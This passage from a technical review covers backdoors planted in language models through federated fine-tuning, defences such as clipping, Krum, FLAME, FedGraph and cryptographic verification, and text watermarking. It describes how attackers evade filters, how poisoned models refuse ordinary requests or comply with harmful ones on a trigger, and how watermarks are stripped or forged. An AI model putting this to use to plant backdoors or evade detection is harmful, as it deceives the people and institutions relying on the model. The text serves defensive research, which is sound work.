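Small adapters didn't prevent the backdoor either. Most of the LoRA tests used unusually large adapters, with a rank of 512 or 1,024, because LLaMA was hard to train with smaller ones. But Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 84% to 92% with rank-16 adapters. The backdoor also worked when patients asked for a clinic in words the server had not used in training, with an ASR of 88% to 92% on medical questions.

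A server has simpler ways to do harm. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be able to edit the model directly, change the hidden instructions that accompany each question, or tamper with documents that the model looks up. It could also try to remove a watermark. The experiment matters mainly because it shows that the server can use what is in the hospitals' records even when the records stay at the hospitals.

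### Protections that Zhu and colleagues tested

Zhu and colleagues first had the clients limit the size of their updates and add random noise, as in differential privacy, a method for hiding the influence of individual records. The noise made the recovered words less reliable, but ASR stayed at 95% to 100%. Even without an attack, the noise lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 7.69 to 3.69. They consider this amount of noise too small to give a real privacy guarantee, and larger amounts made training even worse.

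Secure aggregation also failed to help, with ASR staying at 98% to 100%. These federations had four or six clients, and the sum of so few updates still reveals a lot about the clients' common vocabulary. The result would probably be similar with ten hospitals, but recovering it should be harder with thousands of phones. Secure aggregation only hides the updates and does not stop the server from changing the finished model.

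Clean fine-tuning by a client worked much better. With five questions per batch, it cut ASR from 95% to 80% after 20 batches, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. A hospital would therefore need only about 500 clean questions and answers to remove most of this backdoor, but each hospital would then have a slightly different model.

### What clients could check

The hospitals could also check whether the last change to the model is unusually large. In two tests, the server's fine-tuning changed the model 2.4 and 2.9 times as much as a typical round of training. This check takes almost no extra work, but a server could pass it by keeping its change small.

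For a stronger check, the hospitals can verify that the server has added up their updates correctly. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which the clients do this with a random list of numbers. Suppose two hospitals send updates of (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the random list is (2, 7). Each hospital multiplies its update by the list, item by item, and adds up the results. The hospitals get 13 and 32, which total 45. Doing the same with the correct sum of the updates, (5, 5), also gives 45. If the server returned (5, 6) instead, the result would be 52, and the hospitals would know that something was wrong.

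To prevent the server from choosing a false sum that fits the list, the hospitals generate the list from the server's answer, using a function whose result changes unpredictably if the answer changes at all. Masks hide both the updates and the numbers the hospitals exchange for the check. The hospitals also remove the masks from the sum themselves, so the server never sees the finished model. These measures should stop the attack of Zhu and colleagues, because the server could not read the updates and would have no model to fine-tune. But they would work only if the hospitals used the model they had checked, not a copy the server sent later, and none of them helped the server.

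*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino, 2025) describes a method that lets clients detect tampering with the sum of their updates while keeping the updates hidden. When the server must also filter out suspicious updates, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has it prove that it filtered and averaged the updates by the agreed rule, without revealing any update or how many it rejected. None of these checks would detect poisoned examples on honest clients, because the server would be correctly combining updates that already contain the backdoor.

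The main drawback of cryptographic checks is that they are slow. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, found that one such scheme took 1,934 seconds per round on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 17 million values, so the same scheme would probably take longer on it.

Their alternative takes about one second and uses a backdoor as the check. In each round, one secretly chosen client plants a weak backdoor of its own and tests whether it works in the new shared model. If it doesn't, the server has probably left out that client's update. A server that omits a share $\rho$ of the clients in each of *k* rounds gets caught with probability

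$$1 - (1 - \rho)^k$$

If the server ignored one hospital in ten, the hospitals would have a 65% chance of catching it within 10 rounds and a chance of more than 99.99% within 100.

This check is designed to detect a server that leaves out updates. The server in Zhu and colleagues' work includes every update and then adds something, so the test backdoor might survive and the check would pass. The client also has to enlarge its backdoor tenfold for it to survive averaging, and a server that caps the size of updates would partly undo this. Qin and colleagues tested the method only on small image classifiers, where further training quickly erased each test backdoor. In GPT-2, ordinary backdoors lasted for hundreds of rounds, so test backdoors might accumulate in a language model.

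## Defences that inspect client updates or the finished model

An honest server can try to keep backdoors out by limiting or rejecting suspicious updates before it averages them. It doesn't know the trigger, so it has to rely on some other difference between malicious and honest updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that different defences look for this difference in individual weights, in the distances between updates, or in the updates' directions or history. Recent attacks use updates crafted to look normal on such measures.

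### What each defence treats as suspicious

Clipping targets updates that are too large. The server sets a limit *S* and shortens any longer update $\Delta$ without changing its direction:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

With a length limit of 5, an update of length 50 shrinks to a tenth of its size. A hospital can then no longer multiply its change by ten so that it survives averaging, but a backdoor in an update of normal size passes unchanged.

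Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise. It limits every client's influence rather than singling out particular updates, and relies on the noise to mask whatever remains of a backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that strong noise reduced ASR to 0 for all five triggers they tried, but also made the model write gibberish. With a milder form of noise, ASR stayed between 47% and 87%.

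The coordinate median limits the effect of extreme values. For each weight, the server takes the middle of the values that the clients report. If nine hospitals report changes between −0.02 and 0.03 and the tenth reports 5, the average is about 0.5, but the median stays within the honest range. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. An attacker can get around both rules by staying within the honest range and pushing every weight towards the same end of it.

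Krum compares whole updates and treats those far from the others as suspicious. It gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

and uses only the update with the lowest score. $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to update *i*, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* is the number of malicious clients that the server wants to tolerate. With ten hospitals and *f* = 2, each score covers six neighbours. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

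FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median, and adds noise. FreqFed applies the discrete cosine transform to each client's weights, clusters the clients by their low-frequency components, and averages the weights of those in the largest cluster. This works only if a backdoor changes the low frequencies enough to separate malicious clients from honest ones.

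Dao and colleagues tested several of these defences on a small image classifier, with 10% of the clients malicious. In the repeated attack, malicious clients trained on poisoned pictures whenever the server selected them. In the single-round attack, they all sent scaled updates at once. The table gives ASR in percent, averaged over 30 rounds.

| Defence | What it treats as suspicious | Repeated attack | Single-round attack |
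|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Clipping | Large updates | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Median | Extreme values of single weights | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | Extreme values of single weights | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | Updates far from the others | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| FLAME | Unusual directions and large updates | 84.2 | – |

Clipping stopped the scaled updates but did little against normal-sized ones. Krum stopped the repeated attack, but in the single-round attack it often selected a scaled update because those updates were close to each other. The median and trimmed mean didn't lower ASR during the repeated attack, but after the attack ended, ASR fell below 50% within 6 rounds under the median and 20 under the trimmed mean, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

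Multi-Krum caught more than 80% of malicious updates, but the researchers had told the server how many to expect. The strongest optimised trigger had a 100% success rate against every defence in the table.

### Why language models are harder to protect

A rule that checks one weight at a time can miss a large change in the model, because small shifts add up across many weights. A rank-32 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can have 16,777,216 weights. If an attacker shifts each by 0.001, too little to stand out in any single weight, the total shift, measured as Euclidean distance, is 0.001 × √16,777,216, or about 4.1. With 100 weights, it would be only 0.01. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls such rules weak and instead uses RandEigen, whose error bound doesn't grow with the number of weights.

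Checking the distance between whole updates doesn't necessarily help. If two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each weight, the distance between them is about 41.0. The attacker's shift of 4.1 in an unrelated direction increases this to only 41.2, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Honest updates also vary more when clients have different data. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, give a standard definition of a robust aggregation rule *F* that shows why this matters:

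$$\lVert F(x_1, \ldots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \leq \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

Here *S* is the group of honest clients, $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their updates, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the rule. The right side is $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the average squared distance is 4, the squared error is at most 2. If the hospitals' records differ so much that it is 100, the bound rises to 50, which is too loose to guarantee much.

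A filter can also discard useful updates. If one of the ten hospitals treats only children, its honest updates may look like outliers, and the model may never learn from its patients. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework, can reduce the differences between updates by mixing each one with its nearest neighbours before the filter runs. Mixing would presumably also dilute what only the children's hospital can contribute.

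Differences in how data was distributed among clients may explain why FreqFed's results on language models vary so much. Zhao and colleagues found that it kept ASR near 0 as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but their clients all drew data from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues gave each client a different mix of short and long texts, and FreqFed failed when four of the ten clients were malicious. The attacks also differed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, malicious clients deliberately poisoned half of their data and scaled up their updates by a factor of 1.2.

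In that test, FreqFed excluded 23% of the malicious updates and 52% of the honest ones, and FLAME excluded 19% and 50%. (Chen and colleagues give 15.94% as FLAME's exclusion rate for malicious updates, but their five results average 19%.) In a typical round, FLAME would therefore leave about 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest updates, which helps the attacker by raising the malicious share from 40% to about 52%.

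*Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a newer approach, classifies updates instead of looking for outliers among them. Its detector is trained in advance on LoRA updates labelled as honest or malicious, and works best if real attacks resemble those examples. Another newer approach, ProtegoFed, filters the training data instead of the updates.

### How FedGraph works

FedGraph, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that malicious clients working towards the same backdoor send unusually similar updates. An older defence, FoolsGold, also looks for excessive similarity. FedGraph turns the similarities into a network of clients:

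1. The server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, $\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j / (\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \lVert \Delta_j \rVert)$, and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8. Updates of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, so the server would link those clients.
2. It describes each client by three measures of its position in the network. Degree is the number of clients it is linked to. Betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Closeness is higher when its paths to the other clients are shorter.
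3. It clusters the clients by these three numbers, with a minimum cluster size of just over half of all clients, or six out of ten.
4. It excludes the clients outside the cluster and averages the others' updates, giving more weight to clients that fit the cluster well.

In one example, each of the four malicious clients was linked to the other three, while the six honest clients had no links. The malicious clients' measures were about (3, 0, 0.34), and the honest clients' were all (0, 0, 0). The honest updates were too different to cluster directly, but FedGraph could group the honest clients because they had identical positions in the network.

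Betweenness was zero for all ten clients in this example and a second one, so it can't have helped separate them. But leaving it out reduced average detection across five attacks from 95.5% to 84.5%, a larger drop than from leaving out either of the other measures. Perhaps it matters only in rounds where the groups are less distinct.

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with ten clients, up to 40% of them malicious. They report that it detected 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly excluded 2.33% of honest ones. These averages cover five triggers, but only on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and only for attacks meant to make the model produce negative statements. In a timing test with 50 clients, FedGraph made each round about 20% longer.

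A lone attacker is harder to detect because no other client shares its goal. When only one client was malicious, FedGraph detected just 30% to 40% of that client's updates. The attack was also weak, averaging about 10% ASR with no defence, but training lasted at most 20 rounds. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one persistent attacker among ten clients reached about 99% ASR against a news classifier trained for 50 rounds. A single dishonest hospital might therefore do more harm over longer training than the FedGraph results suggest.

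FedGraph also did worse when clients' data differed more. In the most uneven setting, average detection fell to 85.25%, and for one trigger it fell to 56.25%, with 15% of honest updates excluded. Chen and colleagues considered attackers who use fewer clients or less poison to avoid detection, but they didn't test attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from one another, which would be a more direct way to evade this defence.

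### What the FedGraph tests measured

The table shows how often LLaMA behaved as the attacker wanted with and without a trigger, in percent, averaged over the five triggers.

| Attacker's goal | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative statements | 1.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.4 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
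| Wrong label for film reviews | 45.3 | 71.6 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 44.0 | 47.2 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that FedGraph blocks backdoors. Without a defence, the unwanted behaviour was common when the trigger was present and almost absent otherwise. FedGraph nearly eliminated it, except that refusals remained at 15% and 18% for two of the five triggers.

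In the jailbreak tests, which used harmful requests, the undefended LLaMA model complied almost as often without the trigger as with it, so the poisoned examples had mainly weakened its refusals in general. The results for Qwen were similar, and Mistral complied more often without the trigger. FedGraph protected LLaMA's refusals by excluding malicious clients, but most of the improvement came from preventing this general weakening rather than from removing a hidden behaviour.

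FedGraph made one backdoor easier to see. When the trigger was a statement that the current year is 2024, the undefended model complied with 57% of triggered requests and 45% of others. With FedGraph, it complied with 21% and 0%. The overall danger was much lower, but the gap between triggered and other requests grew from 12 to 21 percentage points.

For film reviews, the defence cut the gap between how often triggered and untriggered reviews got the attacker's label from about 26 points to less than 1. This gap is a better measure of the defence than the 40% of triggered reviews that still got that label, because untriggered reviews got it at nearly the same rate. There are only two possible labels, so if the test included reviews that really were negative, even a perfect classifier would often give the attacker's label.

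The quality of the models' text is a bigger concern. FedGraph's model had a perplexity of 353, which is very poor, though plain averaging gave more than 255,000. Its BLEU score was 0.013 out of 1. Chen and colleagues don't give scores for a model trained without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the damage the attackers caused. A model that writes poorly may also produce fewer of the attacker's chosen sentences, which would make the defence look better than it is.

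### The conflict with secure aggregation

All the filters described above compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. If the hospitals turn secure aggregation off, the server can screen for backdoors but may also recover text from patients' records. Touat and colleagues note that adding noise to each update before sending it also makes malicious updates harder to identify, because honest updates become more varied.

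Clipping is the easiest defence to combine with secure aggregation. In *RoFL* (2021), each client sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its hidden update is within the size limit without revealing anything else. The proofs take a lot of computation, so the server can check a random sample of values instead. If at least 0.5% of the values in a malicious update must break the limit for an attack to work, the chance of missing them all in *k* independent checks is at most

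$$(1 - 0.005)^k$$

About 3,700 checks reduce this to one in 100 million, regardless of how many millions of values the update has.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay that such checks cause. It computes a sum in three rounds of messages, while an earlier protocol with similar guarantees needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. It also finishes the sum even if malicious clients try to disrupt it. But it only limits the size of each update, so it still accepts a backdoored update that stays within the limit.

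Filters that compare updates are far slower when the updates are hidden from the server. One approach splits every value into two random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server. The servers can then calculate the distances between updates together without either one seeing them. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a version of FLAME that works this way took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for one round with 32 clients and an image classifier with 11 million weights.

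Their own system, ABBR, cut this to about 133 seconds by compressing the updates before comparing them. It computes each number in a compressed update by adding or subtracting the original values according to a different random list of signs. For example, the update (3, 1, 2) with the signs (+, −, +) gives 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. For ten clients, 1,599 such numbers per update are usually enough to keep the squared distances between updates within about 10% of their true values. The servers use the compressed updates only for filtering and average the full ones.

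With ABBR, the hospitals would need two servers that don't share their parts with each other. Ma and colleagues object that real federations normally have one server and that adding a second, independent one is costly and risky. ABBR also can't make the underlying filter more accurate, and FLAME performed poorly on language models even with access to every update.

*Giskard* computes an approximate median by counting instead of sorting. Suppose five clients have the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, in a range from 0 to 8. The protocol first counts how many values are at most 4. Three are, which is a majority, so the median is at most 4. It then finds that only two values are at most 2, so the median is above 2. Finally, it finds that three are at most 3, so the median is above 2 and at most 3. Small committees of participants count the hidden answers and add noise to each total.

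Touat and colleagues designed the protocol for networks without a central server and tested it with up to a million participants. It tolerates malicious participants if they make up less than a quarter of the total, which means at most two of ten hospitals. It shares the median's weakness against small shifts in many weights.

Trusted hardware could avoid these restrictions on the choice of filter. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) uses an enclave, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the server's operator shouldn't be able to read. Clients check which program the enclave is running before they send it their encrypted updates. In principle, the enclave could run FedGraph, but the hospitals would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

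The proofs of correct filtering in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* don't solve the privacy problem, because the server still sees every update. The paper also explains that the median and Krum are hard to combine with cryptography because the steps in sorting and comparing depend on the data, and hiding which steps are taken slows the computation.

### Testing the finished adapter

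Tests on the finished adapter work with secure aggregation because they need only the combined result. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) compares two such tests. Its adapters turn a Qwen model into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. A backdoor makes the filter label malicious prompts as harmless if they begin with a citation of an internet standard (an RFC).

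The behavioural test adds 21 phrases to known malicious prompts and records how often the filter passes them. If one phrase works much better than the others, the adapter is suspicious. For example, with success rates of 0%, 0%, 4% and 96% for four phrases, the highest is 71 points above the average, well over Lelle's threshold of 2.5 points.

This test separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even without the exact trigger, as long as some of the test phrases cited other RFCs. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the test caught 25 of the 30 and missed five with weak backdoors. The strong backdoors responded to almost any RFC citation but rarely to similar citations of other standards, so the test phrases have to be close to the actual trigger. It is also hard to predict which phrases will be close enough. In a Llama model trained on the same trigger, the backdoor responded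 to the word "per" at the start of the citation instead of "RFC".

The other test examines only the adapter's weights. Each adapter in the study changes 196 matrices, and Lelle measured how much the size of the change varies between them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every poisoned adapter showed more variation than any clean one. The AUC, which is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, was therefore 1.0. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the random starting values affected the weights more than the backdoor did.

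The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. To set their own threshold, the hospitals would need several adapters known to be clean, trained on the same base model at the same rank. The behavioural threshold worked on the larger model without adjustment, although Lelle tested fewer adapters there.

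Both tests used few clean adapters, so their false-alarm rates are uncertain. Even a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample of four.

A medical chatbot would be harder to test than Lelle's filter, which has only two labels, one of them clearly wrong for a malicious prompt. The hospitals' testers would have to guess both the trigger and the harm, and praise for a clinic might look like an ordinary helpful answer. Testing the adapter's weights would miss a backdoor in the frozen base model. The behavioural test runs the adapter and base model together, so it could find such a backdoor, but only if the testers used a phrase close enough to the trigger. If the tests found nothing, the hospitals could still fine-tune the model on clean data as a precaution.

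## Watermarks in generated text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Most text watermarks change how the software picks tokens, without changing the model's weights. These watermarks are easy to add, but anyone who has the weights can generate text without a watermark.

### Counting green tokens

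Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme in 2023. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how it works for each token:

1. The software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function. This always returns the same number for the same input, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key.
2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary at random into green tokens, which make up a share $\gamma$ of the total, and red ones.
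3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's score for every green token and then picks a token as usual.

Adding $\delta$ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 if $\delta$ is 2. Suppose "water" and "fluids" are equally likely after "drink plenty of", and only "water" is green. The probability of "water" then rises from 50% to 88%. But after "type 2", the probability of "diabetes" might be 99.9%, and it falls only to 99.3% even if "diabetes" is red and every alternative is green.

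To test a text, the hospitals recreate the green list at each position and count the green tokens. This takes the key but not the model. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the z-score gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would contain on average:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of this length would score as high. The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence of a watermark in a short text. With 13 green tokens out of 20, the z-score is 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked texts would score at least as high.

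### Schemes that keep the model's probabilities

The green list makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme in 2022 that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. In the version that *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes, the key and the preceding tokens determine a random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token *i* in the vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the token's probability, the software picks the token with the largest value of

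$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.6 and a random number of 0.5, while "fluids" has 0.4 and 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the software picks "fluids". Over all possible random numbers, it still picks "water" exactly 60% of the time. The method is also called Gumbel sampling, because adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities has the same effect.

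The detector recalculates the random number assigned to each token in the text. These numbers average 0.5 in unmarked text and are higher in marked text, because a token with a large random number is more likely to be chosen. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the larger number is chosen, and that number averages 2/3.

The probabilities stay the same only on average over many keys. With a single key, the same preceding tokens always produce the same random numbers, so the model may choose the same next token whenever that context recurs. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) note in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* that Aaronson's scheme can shift the distribution because its assumptions hold only partly in practice.

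*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* describes a method by Kuditipudi and colleagues in which a key fixes a sequence of random numbers in advance, without hashing. The software uses this sequence to choose successive tokens without changing the output distribution. The detector looks for the alignment at which the text best fits the sequence, so if an editor deletes a word, the text after it shifts along the sequence but can still match.

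### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. It first draws a set of candidates, which can include duplicates, from the model's probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with new scores for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

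A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why the probabilities don't change on average. Suppose "water" has a probability of 70% and "fluids" 30%. There are four equally likely combinations of scores:

- If only "water" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "fluids", which gives it a 91% chance.
- If only "fluids" scores 1, "water" wins only if both candidates are "water", which happens 49% of the time.
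- If both score 1 or both score 0, "water" wins 70% of the time.

The average of 91%, 49%, 70% and 70% is 70%. But the winning tokens have an average score of about 0.61, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, and the detector checks for this excess. A real tournament has many rounds, so each token provides several scores.

DeepMind tested the scheme on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini model. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked responses. Raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, although such ratings could miss a small loss of accuracy in medical advice. Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models and found no effect on quality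 in its own tests.

### Predictable text, rewriting and forgery

All these schemes need places where the model could reasonably have chosen a different word. In the one-round tournament, the average score is 0.625 when two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.505 when one has a probability of 99%. The number of tokens needed for a given level of confidence grows with the inverse square of the excess over 0.5, so the predictable text would have to be more than 600 times as long. Anthropic lists factual passages, computer code and light proofreading as cases where the watermark is weak. A list of drug names and doses would probably have the same problem.

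Rewriting weakens the watermark by breaking up the token sequences it depends on. Suppose somebody replaces one in five tokens of the 200-token text at random. If the hash uses one preceding token, a token and its predecessor both remain unchanged 64% of the time, and the expected z-score falls from 4.2 to 2.7. If it uses four preceding tokens, all five remain unchanged only 33% of the time, and the expected z-score falls to 1.4. A paraphrase that replaces nearly every token leaves no usable signal.

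Translation by an unmarked program has the same effect, since every token changes. If the marked model translates a text, the result carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, so a leaflet written by a doctor at one of the hospitals could test positive. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark does not show who originally wrote the text, and that the absence of one does not rule out AI. In several older Claude models, the watermark may be unreliable when the user changes the settings that control random sampling.

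A forger tries to add the watermark to text that the model did not write. Someone who collects enough marked text can learn part of the pattern without knowing the key. If the hash uses only one preceding token, the green list after "a" is always the same, so a forger might notice that "mild" follows "a" unusually often in the marked model's text and conclude that it is green there. With enough such pairs, the forger could write harmful advice that the detector attributes to the hospitals' model. Hashing more preceding tokens makes the pattern much harder to learn, because there are far more combinations, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove by rewriting.

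### Why a federation cannot rely on sampling

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that anyone with a model's weights can calculate its original probabilities and sample from them directly. They discuss models that anyone can download, but a federation has the same problem on a smaller scale. A dishonest hospital could remove the watermark just by running its copy in standard software.

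Honest hospitals would also need the key to mark the text they generate. If all ten share one key, any of them can forge the watermark, and a leak at one hospital affects them all. If each has its own key, a positive test points to a particular hospital, and a leaked key affects only that hospital. However, a hospital can still generate text without using its key.

The hospitals could agree that all patients must use one central service that adds the watermark. This would reliably mark the official chatbot's text, but a member could still run its training copy privately.

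Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a minor concern for open models, because a user can often get harmful text from the model itself, and that text may carry a genuine watermark. Likewise, a hospital that wanted to embarrass the others would not need to learn the green lists if it could get the shared model to write bad advice.

### Training the watermark into the weights

If the weights themselves produce marked text, standard software will generate it without a key. The most common way to achieve this is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is the original model with a sampling watermark, and the student starts as a copy of the original and learns to match the teacher's altered probabilities. Gloaguen and colleagues give the training objective as

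$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\left(f_w(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}), \xi),\; p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ gives the original model's probabilities for the next token after the text $x_{<t}$, $f_w$ applies the watermark to them with the key $\xi$, and $p_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the watermarked ones and grows as they differ. In the "water" and "fluids" example, the student learns to give "water" a probability of 88% by itself, so the usual green-list detector works on its text.

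Another option is to fine-tune the student on text the teacher generated. This works because a model can pick up a watermark from its training data.

GaussMark changes the weights directly, without training. The owner adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps these numbers, $\varepsilon$, as the key. To test a text, the detector calculates the gradient *G* of the text's log-probability with respect to those weights, which is the direction in which changing them would make the text more likely. It then measures how well this direction agrees with the noise:

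$$Z = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot G}{\sigma \lVert G \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In a model with only two weights, where $\varepsilon$ is (0.6, −0.8) and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a text with the gradient (3, −4) scores 2, while one with the gradient (4, 3) scores 0. The noise makes the marked model more likely to write certain texts. Unmarked text is unrelated to the noise, so its score averages zero. Detection takes more work than counting green tokens, because the hospitals must run the text through the model and calculate gradients.

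### Survival under fine-tuning and merging

Gloaguen and colleagues put several watermarks into LLaMA2-7B, modified the weights in common ways and tested 100 generated texts of 200 tokens each. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the detector found the watermark, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. A result near 5% means the watermark is gone.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Distilled Kuditipudi scheme | GaussMark |
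|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Storing weights at 4-bit precision (NF4) | 98 | 77 | 97 |
| Merging equally with the original model | 50 | 15 | 68 |
| Merging one part marked with nine parts original | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| LoRA on general web text, 500 steps | 76 | 14 | 86 |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 10 | 29 |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99 | 47 | 96 |
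| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 12 | 66 |

Compression hardly affected the watermarks because it is designed to preserve the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on unmarked text did much more damage. A text watermark affects word choice throughout ordinary text, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, so unmarked training data repeatedly conflicts with it.

LoRA damaged the watermarks less than full fine-tuning did, as it does with backdoors. But the high detection scores after training on mathematics are misleading, because the researchers tested the models on news text. Detection dropped significantly when they tested on mathematics.

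*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a distilled green list. The detection rate was about 98% at first, using a stricter threshold with 1% false alarms. After the researchers fine-tuned the model for a particular subject or language, the rate fell to 15–25% in that area and 28–40% elsewhere. For the hospitals, the watermark would therefore probably be weakest in medical advice, the text they most want to trace.

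Merging matters for federations because FedAvg also averages weights. To a first approximation, averaging a marked model equally with an unmarked one halves the shift in the scores of green tokens. A bonus of 2 becomes 1, and the probability of "water" in the earlier example drops from 88% to 73%. If only one of ten hospitals trains the watermark into its copy, the bonus falls to 0.2 and the probability to 55%, compared with 50% in the original model. The one-to-nine merge in the table suggests that the detector would find nothing after a single round. The hospital could train the watermark in again every round, much as a malicious client renews a backdoor.

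A watermark put into the base model before the first round avoids this dilution, as an inherited backdoor does, although LoRA adapters can still counteract it. A dishonest hospital could weaken the watermark by fine-tuning all the weights on unmarked text. If it had the base model from before the watermark was added, it could also try attaching the finished adapter to that model. A watermark in the adapter would be harder to discard, because the adapter also contains the medical training.

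Scharff and colleagues propose a training method that prepares the watermark for merging. At each step, they choose a random number $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 and form a temporary merged model,

$$\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$$

where $\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta_0$ is the unmarked original. They then adjust $\theta$ so that the merged model matches the marked teacher. The student therefore has to learn a watermark that still works when its weights make up only part of the average.

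With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, compared with ordinary distillation. Before merging, the two methods had similar detection rates (98.0% and 98.7% on English text) and similar text quality. The improvement held for merging methods that the researchers had not used in training. GaussMark has no comparable protection yet. In their test, its detection rate fell from about 89% to 34% after an equal merge with the original model. This drop is larger than the one in the table, partly because the threshold was stricter.

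The lower limit of 0.1 for $\alpha$ happens to equal one hospital's share in a federation of ten. But the method prepares the watermark for merges with the original model, whereas the other nine hospitals would send updates from training on medical text. None of these experiments used federated training.

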